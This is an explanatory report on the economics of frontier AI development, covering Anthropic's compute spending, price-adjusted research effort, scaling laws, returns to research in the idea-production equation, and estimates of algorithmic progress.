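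| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

The last two rows are estimates, because Anthropic runs all its work on the same pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them. The last row also includes employees using Claude for any kind of work, not just research. Research and internal use together rose from about half of the total to about two thirds, so Anthropic's research spending probably grew faster than its total bill. At OpenAI, research's share fell in 2025.

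Before the prospectus, analysts estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training. Epoch AI treated this as research compute and calculated another $2.7 billion for inference from the reported revenue and profit margin. The two add up to $6.8 billion, about 7 percent less than the prospectus total of $7.33 billion. If the inference figure was right, about $4.6 billion of the prospectus total went to research and other uses. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to final training runs.

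Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's total costs was further off, at $9.7 billion compared with operating expenses of $12.65 billion in the prospectus. Epoch AI had added the company's revenue to a projected loss that, by definition, excluded depreciation and amortization, which may explain part of the difference. Press figures can evidently be accurate for one line of a budget and inaccurate for another, so growth calculated from a press figure for one year and an audited figure for the next may be an artifact of the change in source.

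### Why amortization matters

A company pays for a data center up front but uses the equipment for years. Amortization spreads the purchase price over those years, so that the cost of each training run includes only its share. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the purchase is spread evenly over five years, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, and a three-month training run that uses all of it costs $2.1 billion. If the owner chooses three years instead, because chips go out of date quickly, the same run costs $3.4 billion. Attributing the whole $38 billion to a model trained in that run would overstate its cost more than tenfold.

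Spreading the cost of chips over three years or five has little effect on measured growth between two generations, provided the analyst uses the same period for both. Switching from renting to buying distorts the comparison more. A rental fee already spreads the cost over time, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all their chips. But Anthropic is starting to buy chips and install them in rented data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Its cash spending could then jump well before it uses the compute, and comparing that spending with earlier cash spending would exaggerate the growth of its research.

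Contracts for future compute are an even less direct measure of a research budget. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's contracts at about $800 billion, while Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such totals combine deals with different terms and are not interchangeable. Most of the money pays for chips that Anthropic will receive over several years, and the company records the expense only as the compute becomes available.

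### Counting researchers

Staff are the other large part of a research budget. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates of 2-fold to 3-fold growth a year for leading developers between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

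Cunningham and colleagues point out that not all employees are researchers. A company's headcount could triple from 1,000 to 3,000 while its research staff only doubles from 500 to 1,000. Such a shift is plausible at companies that have recently built large businesses. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose fivefold in 2025, twice as fast as its research and development costs, although much of that rise may have come from advertising and other purchases rather than staff.

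A count of researchers would still weight a new graduate and the inventor of an important method equally. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separated from engineers. None of the estimates above breaks staff down this way.

### Adjusting for prices

A research budget can triple without tripling the research it pays for. Ordinary inflation figures are no help with the adjustment, because compute has been getting cheaper quickly while salaries have not. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to build a suitable price index. Since spending is price times quantity, its growth splits into the growth of prices and the growth of quantities. The quantities are the research effort, so:

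growth of research effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

Input price growth is the average of the inputs' price growth rates, measured in natural logarithms and weighted by each input's share of spending. In an illustrative case, a budget triples in a year, with 70 percent of it spent on compute and 30 percent on staff. Compute gets cheaper by a factor of 1.49, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023, and pay rises 10 percent.

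- The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099, so this is the growth of spending.
- The price of compute changes by −0.399, and 70 percent of that is −0.279.
- Pay changes by 0.095, and 30 percent of that is 0.029.
- Input prices as a whole therefore change by −0.250.
- Research effort grows by 1.099 + 0.250 = 1.349, and e to the power 1.349 is about 3.9.

The budget triples, but real research effort rises about 3.9-fold. Counting the inputs directly gives the same result. If spending on compute and staff each triples, the developer gets 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, times as much compute and 3 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.7, times as much staff. The geometric mean of these two increases, weighted by spending, is about 3.9.

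The 70 percent is a reasonable guess for compute's share. In Epoch AI's breakdown, compute made up about 75 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and about 72 percent of Z.ai's. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was closer to 59 percent, but the press reports didn't separate staff from other costs. Some staff at all three companies did no research, so compute's true share was probably higher. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running AI models as research assistants, which Cunningham and colleagues would count as a separate input. They found no data on how much developers spend on it.

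The answer depends more on what happens to the price of compute than on the exact shares.

| Change to the example | Growth of research effort |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9-fold |
| Compute is 50 percent of spending instead of 70 | 3.5-fold |
| Pay rises 50 percent instead of 10 | 3.5-fold |
| The price of compute stays the same | 2.9-fold |
| The price of compute rises 40 percent | 2.3-fold |

Shares of spending can serve as weights because a developer that spends its money well will keep buying chips until another million dollars of chips helps research no more than another million dollars of staff. The share of the budget that goes to each input then matches how much research responds to it. This works less well if the developer can't buy as many chips as it wants. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute exceeds what it has, so compute may matter more to its research than compute's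 share of the budget suggests. The formula can also misread changes in pay. If average pay rises because a company hires better researchers, part of the increase buys more research, but the formula wrongly counts that part as inflation.

Cunningham and colleagues use a much simpler estimate for their model. They estimate that staff and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year, so research effort also grows threefold, however the two are weighted. But their figure for experimental compute comes from the growth of AI chips worldwide, and OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. With compute at 70 percent of spending, using fourfold growth for experimental compute would raise the estimated growth in research effort to about 3.7-fold a year, assuming that experiments kept the same share of OpenAI's compute.

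### Whether compute keeps getting cheaper

If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance every year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by about a third a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would have bought about 2.6 times as much performance when GPT-5 was released as when GPT-4 was released 29 months earlier. Comparing the dollar costs of models released this far apart therefore understates how much more compute the newer one could have used.

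This figure matches Epoch AI's estimates for training, but they are a weak check because they cover a different period and allow a wide range. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year and training compute rose 4-fold to 6-fold, so any annual improvement in compute per dollar between 1.14-fold and 1.71-fold would have matched.

Chips are also only part of the price of compute. According to Epoch AI, servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center, and the rest goes to costs such as the building and power supply. If only the servers became cheaper for each operation, the price of compute would fall by a factor of about 1.27 a year instead of 1.49. The actual figure is probably between the two, since newer chips need less electricity and cooling for the same work.

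Developers that rent chips may not see compute prices fall at all. Dwarkesh reports that spot prices, which customers pay for chips at short notice, had risen more than 40 percent from their low point in February 2026. Large blocks of the newest chips cost even more. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of them, about twice the spot price. Anthropic told investors that the compute it buys on short terms typically costs more per unit. A dollar therefore bought less computing on the same chips than it had in February, although a developer that moves to a chip twice as fast can pay 40 percent more for it and still get more computing per dollar.

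This makes recent spending growth hard to interpret. If Anthropic's compute spending rises fourfold in a year while the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.49, it gets six times as much compute. If the price instead rises 40 percent, it gets 2.9 times as much. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it was probably still paying older prices for some of its chips in 2026, and the actual increase is likely between the two.

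## How rising investment keeps progress steady while returns fall

Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and research effort at the leading developers has recently grown perhaps 3-fold. Growth this fast can keep progress steady even when each further improvement takes much more compute and research than the last. Improvements take more compute because each extra unit improves a model less, and more research because better methods become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones.

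### Equal gains from ever larger training runs

Suppose a model's score on some index rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in its training budget. Raising the budget from $100 million to $1 billion adds 10 points. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion adds another 10, but the gain per dollar is a tenth as large.

The gain per year doesn't have to fall. The cost of training leading models has grown 3.5-fold a year, and a budget growing at that rate increases tenfold in about 22 months. The developer then gains 5.4 points every year for as long as that growth continues. The table compares this budget with two others, all starting from $1 billion, assuming that methods and the price of compute stay the same.

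| Training budget | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold every year, to $43 billion | 5.4 points | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Rises by $2.5 billion every year, to $8.5 billion | 5.4 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Rises to $3.5 billion and stays there | 5.4 points | 0 | 0 |

All three developers show the same progress after one year. In the second year, progress slows by more than half for the developer in the second row, even though its spending rises every year.

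The assumption of equal gains per tenfold increase comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Most of them predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual form:

loss = floor + K × compute^(−κ)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and K is a constant. The exponent κ sets how quickly the excess loss, the part above the floor, shrinks as compute grows. The formula assumes that developers divide compute optimally between training a larger model and training on more text, each of which has diminishing returns.

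With Lu's illustrative κ of 0.063, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.063), or 0.865, which removes 13.5 percent of it. The next tenfold increase removes 13.5 percent of what is left. To halve the excess loss, a developer needs 2^(1/0.063), or about 60,000, times as much compute, which would take almost seven years at 5-fold growth a year. Because each equal step removes the same percentage of a shrinking excess loss, an equal absolute reduction takes a larger multiple of compute each time.

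### Loss is a poor guide to useful capability

A scaling law predicts how loss changes when compute changes by some factor, but as Lu points out, it doesn't guarantee a particular level of capability for a given budget. It also works best for pre-training. Researchers haven't agreed on a formula for post-training or for extra inference compute, and developers now get much of their improvement from both.

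How steeply returns seem to fall also depends on how one scores the model. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gave an example based on an earlier generation of models. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65 percent to about 75 percent. The projected share was 80 percent for $1 billion and 90 percent for $1 trillion.

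The pass rate rises 10 points with the first tenfold increase in spending, 5 with the second, and 10 with the last thousandfold increase, so returns measured this way fall sharply. The failure rate falls more evenly, from 35 percent to 25, 20 and 10. The step to $1 billion removes a fifth of the remaining failures, and the step to $1 trillion halves them, which is also about a fifth per tenfold increase. Someone who has to find and fix the failures would see much steadier progress than someone who looks only at the pass rate.

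The projection was a poor forecast of what models could do. CSET noted that record pass rates had already exceeded these numbers because people found better ways to use existing models. It also said that a small improvement in performance might unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while usefulness jumps suddenly or doesn't noticeably change.

Developers can also get some of their growth in compute from better efficiency instead of larger budgets. In Lu's model, a developer has the same power supply every year, but its chips and software do more computing per unit of energy. If that efficiency doubles every 16 months, the developer accumulates 14.5 times its starting compute over four years, compared with 5 times if efficiency stays the same. Lu concludes that scaling can't continue without repeated doublings of efficiency. This is too strong while budgets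 are still multiplying, but it becomes more plausible as budgets approach what investors can afford. Improving efficiency takes research, which also has falling returns.

### The idea-production equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. For AI it can be written as:

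dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how much researchers add to it per year, E is research effort, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so λ may be lower. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort produces only about 1.41 times the progress.

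The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort brings the same percentage gain every year, but if it is above 0, the percentage gain shrinks as efficiency rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

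Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

For this growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. With growth rates measured in natural logarithms, that means λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A). Rearranging gives the steady state:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If research effort triples every year and the return is 1, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. With the same growth in effort, efficiency grows 1.73-fold a year if the return is 0.5 and ninefold if it is 2.

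Efficiency tends to move toward this steady state. If it grows faster than the steady rate, A^β grows faster than E^λ and efficiency growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up. Constant growth in research effort therefore eventually produces constant growth in efficiency, whether the return is high or low. A steady trend in efficiency doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as they used to be, because researchers may be working much harder for each one.

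### What happens when research effort stops growing

If research effort stays fixed, the equation implies that A^β rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With a β of 1, for instance, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

The table starts from a developer whose effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, so its return to research is 1. In the last three columns, effort stops growing at the start of year 1.

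| Growth in efficiency | Effort keeps tripling | Effort stops growing, β = 0.25 | Effort stops growing, β = 0.5 | Effort stops growing, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.0-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Year 2 | 3.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Year 3 | 3.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| All three years | 27-fold | 11-fold | 7.0-fold | 4.3-fold |

Progress slows but doesn't stop, since the researchers are still at work. How quickly it slows depends on β. The return to research is the same in every column, and so would be the developer's past record, so knowing the return isn't enough to forecast how quickly progress will slow.

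Historical data are rarely enough to estimate λ and β separately. When effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, their logarithms rise together, and many combinations of λ and β fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in US economic data from 1948 to 2014, where research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974. For separating λ from β, those 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations.

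### Computer chips as the model case

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth rate each researcher produces. Chip density had doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an early version of the study, put the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that reduces productivity to one eighteenth in a little over four decades.

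Moore's law looked like steady progress because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI developers are also increasing their research effort, but much faster. If that effort triples every year, it grows 18-fold in 32 months. If efficiency also grows at a constant rate, research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by two thirds every year.

Such a fall can occur even when the return to research is high. Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 0.35 a year in natural logarithms, and chip research effort grew by about 0.068 a year. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues compare productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year with growth in research input of 5.15 percent, which gives a return of 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but extra research produced far more progress in chips.

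These calculations depend on an accurate count of researchers, and Erdil and colleagues raise several objections to the count used. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' pay, based on the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But a college graduate in 1949 was a very different worker from one in 2015. The people drawn in by a larger research budget may also be less productive than existing researchers, in which case real research effort grew more slowly than the estimate.

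It is also hard to decide whose work to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't build a series that covered all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In AI, counting only the staff of a few companies leaves out university researchers whose ideas those companies use. A narrow count also usually grows faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from a small base.

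Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research input and productivity were linked in the US data. The link wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), so they couldn't rule out that the measured input had no effect. This is more a weakness of the evidence than a reason to think research is useless, because when two series both rise smoothly, it is hard to see how one responds to changes in the other. The researchers didn't run the same test on chips, but they think similar criticism applies, and they cite earlier critics who found the chip result especially sensitive to which research is counted.

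### Estimates for chess, vision and language models

Chess programs offer better data. Erdil and colleagues followed the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. They measured efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling of speed. Fitting the full equation to 255 data points, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83.

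Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of testing, 23 percent, would have given a return of 2.4, almost three times as high. This shortcut works well when effort and efficiency have both settled into steady growth, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the table above, a developer with a β of 1 still improved its efficiency 2.1-fold in the first year after its effort stopped growing, so dividing by the growth in effort, which was zero, would give an infinite return.

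In the chess estimate, testing and progress were clearly linked (p = 0.004), but developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, so some of the link may run the other way.

AI models have no comparable record, so analysts usually have to work with one average rate of improvement. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used such averages to estimate returns for computer vision and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought compared efficiency gains with input growth across several fields. Tadepalli presents these results alongside a new estimate.

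| Field | Source | Return to research | Range | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of the program |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Published papers |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Published papers |
| Several kinds of software | Forethought | None given | 1–4 | Varies |
| AI models, mostly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at leading developers |

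Tadepalli also lists Davidson and Houlden's estimate for computer vision, which is 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Tadepalli's own range and the one for chess are 95 percent intervals. Tadepalli calculated the chess interval from the published standard error.

Returns differ between kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues estimate a return of 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under constraints. Neither estimate is precise, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a figure for chess or vision applies to language models.

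### Where 1.07 comes from

Tadepalli's estimate is the ratio of two growth rates, 0.92/0.86, both in natural logarithms per year. The 0.92 is the growth rate of efficiency, equal to a factor of about 2.5 a year, and is a weighted average of four published estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 for how fast the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions is falling. Researchers derived it from the prices of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Three estimates based on training, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, share the other half equally.

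The 0.86 is the growth rate of staff at leading developers since late 2022, a factor of about 2.4 a year. With a return of 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

Both numbers are uncertain. Published rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten or more, and using only the lowest of the four would give a return of 0.1. The periods don't match either, because the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025. Staff growth also sped up sharply with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If efficiency hasn't yet caught up with this faster growth in effort, the calculated return is too low.

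The measure of research growth used in the denominator matters just as much. Tadepalli counts only staff, but AI research also uses large amounts of experimental compute, which has grown faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that total research effort triples each year, a growth rate of 1.10 in natural logarithms. Using that rate lowers the return from 1.07 to 0.84.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates show the same sensitivity. In a second approach, they measured effort using OpenAI's staff, which grew at 0.85 a year, and its spending on compute, which grew at 1.3. With two thirds of the weight on compute, effort grew at 1.15. They put efficiency growth at 1.1, so the return is about 0.96, roughly half their estimate from published papers. But this measure of effort leaves out academic research, which probably grows more slowly than OpenAI's. Including it would slow the growth of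 effort and raise the return. The existing evidence isn't enough to establish whether the return for language models is above or below 1.

### Why a return of 1 matters, and what else does

As long as most research effort comes from people and purchased compute, progress can be steady whether the return on that effort is above or below 1. If effort triples every year, efficiency grows 2.4-fold a year with a return of 0.8 and 3.7-fold a year with a return of 1.2.

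The number 1 becomes important if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and better methods make models cheaper to run as well as to train. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E in the equation gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

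If λ is larger than β, the return is above 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, without any new staff or chips. If the return is below 1, each improvement adds less research capacity than the next one requires, and growth slows. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

This result assumes that AI researchers are the only input. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms don't create more chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a 1 percent increase in experimental compute raises research effort by about two thirds of a percent, while a 1 percent increase in labor raises it by about one third of a percent. If only labor grows, the effective return is a third of the measured one. Their estimate then falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision.

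Dividing by three assumes that extra labor can partly make up for missing compute, which nobody has established. Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that labor could replace compute quite easily if they counted all research compute as one input. When they assumed that researchers needed experiments close to the size of the largest models, they found that labor could hardly replace compute at all. In that case, even a very high return to research couldn't keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Much depends on whether AI researchers could learn enough from small experiments.

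People may also remain necessary for part of the work. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates on its own only if AI becomes more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and also becomes capable of a growing share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread over more work.

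Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to calculate a separate return for this growth in capability and gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of runaway progress. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could make acceleration harder, and any research judgment beyond the best human level, which could make it easier.

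Another problem with using the equation this far from the data behind it is that it sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it predicts that a sudden, enormous increase in researchers would produce enormous progress almost immediately. But experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill therefore think the equation could greatly overstate the speedup from automated research.

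Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI models already help research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or compute. They calculate that, for that to happen, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Based on the speedups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents became available. The calculation is rough, and they see signs that the figure is rising. If it is about right, AI assistance adds to research effort but can't yet replace growing budgets.

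## How progress is divided between compute and better algorithms

To estimate the return to research, analysts need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. This is hard to measure because better methods show up only as more capable models, which have usually used more compute as well. Analysts separate the two effects with growth accounting. They measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement that the extra compute should have produced, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists estimate a country's productivity growth in the same way, by subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines from total growth.

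The progress that growth in compute doesn't explain includes the effects of better algorithms, better training data, and any error in the estimate of compute. If a developer used half as much compute as analysts think, its methods are twice as efficient as they look.

### Subtracting what compute explains

The calculation needs a rule for how capability responds to compute. The usual assumption is that a model gains k points on some index for every tenfold increase in effective compute. With growth in orders of magnitude a year, this gives:

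growth of algorithmic efficiency = (yearly gain in capability ÷ k) − growth of training compute

The ECI has recently risen about 14 points a year, and training compute has grown 5-fold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (k = 10), compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points. Getting the other 7 from compute would have taken another 5-fold increase each year, so algorithmic efficiency must have grown 5-fold a year too. Other values of k give very different answers.

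| Points per tenfold increase in compute (k) | Points a year from compute | Points left over | Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7-fold a year |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5-fold a year |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11-fold a year |

The two trends cover different periods, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The first row uses the slope that Cunningham and colleagues found by fitting a line through the ECI scores and training compute of many models. That slope probably overstates the effect of compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from better methods. To isolate the effect of compute, an analyst needs models built with the same methods at different sizes, and few developers publish such families.

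The share of progress due to algorithms is the logarithm of growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the logarithm of growth in effective compute. The next table assumes that training compute grows 5-fold a year.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15-fold a year | 41 percent |
| 6-fold a year | 30-fold a year | 53 percent |
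| 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year | 59 percent |

The choice of rate therefore determines whether compute or algorithms contributed more. The shares look fairly close together only because they are calculated from logarithms. Over two years, the rates in the first row imply a 225-fold increase in effective compute, and those in the last row imply a 2,500-fold increase.

### What the main estimates found

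*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to 3, and most later work starts from this figure. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The estimate comes from fitting scaling laws, with an added term for better methods, to more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. The tests measured how well a model predicts the next word in two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank.

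That interval now looks too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the same study, recalculated with updated data. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

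Analysts can also divide progress among its causes with Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average each one's contribution. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied this to image recognition and attributed about 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to more data. For language models, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports a software share of 5 to 40 percent from the Shapley method and 35 percent from a separate Epoch AI estimate. Ho thought the second figure was higher probably because it assumed slower growth in compute. The algorithms' share will be smaller if compute grew faster between the models an analyst compares.

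Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone study used a much wider measure of capability, combining 38 benchmarks for 179 models. It estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because each Llama family contains several sizes built in much the same way. It then calculated how much of every other model's capability compute did not explain, and how fast that remainder grew. The central estimate is 6-fold a year, ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the family. A different statistical fit gave 20-fold, and directly tracking how much compute models needed for a given capability gave about 10-fold. Much of the spread arises because k was estimated from only a dozen Llama models.

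Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much compute and better algorithms each contributed to growth in METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated the effect of compute from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. If training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, compute alone would have roughly doubled the horizon each year. The horizon actually grew about 3.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

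On those figures, better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizon and compute for 54 percent. The 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the software share could be from 31 to 71 percent. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the larger ones. Correcting for this reduced the flattening but did not eliminate it. If extra compute helps leading models less than it helped these two families, the software share is above 46 percent.

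In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would therefore slow too, and horizons would grow at less than 46 percent of their old pace.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 (95 percent) |
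| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 2–37 (95 percent) |
| Epoch AI, Rosetta Stone study | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 2–50 (95 percent) |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 (80 percent) |

Epoch AI's overall guess is higher than the other three estimates partly because they miss much of the progress in post-training. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend, but estimates of the gain from a single technique usually fall between 5-fold and 30-fold. Epoch AI is not confident in its overall guess and says it might change from one day to the next. The evidence supports little more precision than "several-fold a year" for progress from better algorithms.

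### Catching up with an old model and advancing the frontier

Some estimates are far higher. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked for the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score. The scores were on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, the minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels. Epoch AI lists the researcher's overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

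The training compute needed to reach a given score can fall quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year.

The method is fragile because a few unusual models can determine the whole trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold saving every month would compound to a saving of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. That is far faster than anyone thinks methods improved. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Newer models may also score well because developers tuned them to the benchmarks or let them use more inference compute, and training compute doesn't measure either effect.

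Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show only how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that some model already has. Progress between successive frontier generations depends on how much further the best-funded developers can get with better methods. This is harder to measure because the comparison would require a very large model built with older methods, and nobody has trained one.

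Catching up is often easier than leading. The follower knows that the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader reached it. It can also train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. This saved compute but did not produce a model better than BERT, and the 3 percent excludes the compute Google used to train BERT.

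Multiplying a catch-up rate by the growth of frontier compute can therefore badly overstate the growth of effective compute. For example, if efficiency grew 20-fold a year and compute grew 5-fold, effective compute would grow 100-fold. The ECI would then be rising only 7 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, less than half the slope that Cunningham and colleagues found. The frontier rate could in principle be higher than the catch-up rate, because if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, matching the gain from a good new method could take an enormous amount of compute. Existing data are not enough to determine how far apart the two rates are.

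### Methods that help more at larger scale

If methods had become 10 times as efficient each year, they would have become a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Epoch AI notes that the two models look too similar for such a large gain. Both are Transformers, the design that has dominated language models since Google researchers introduced it in 2017.

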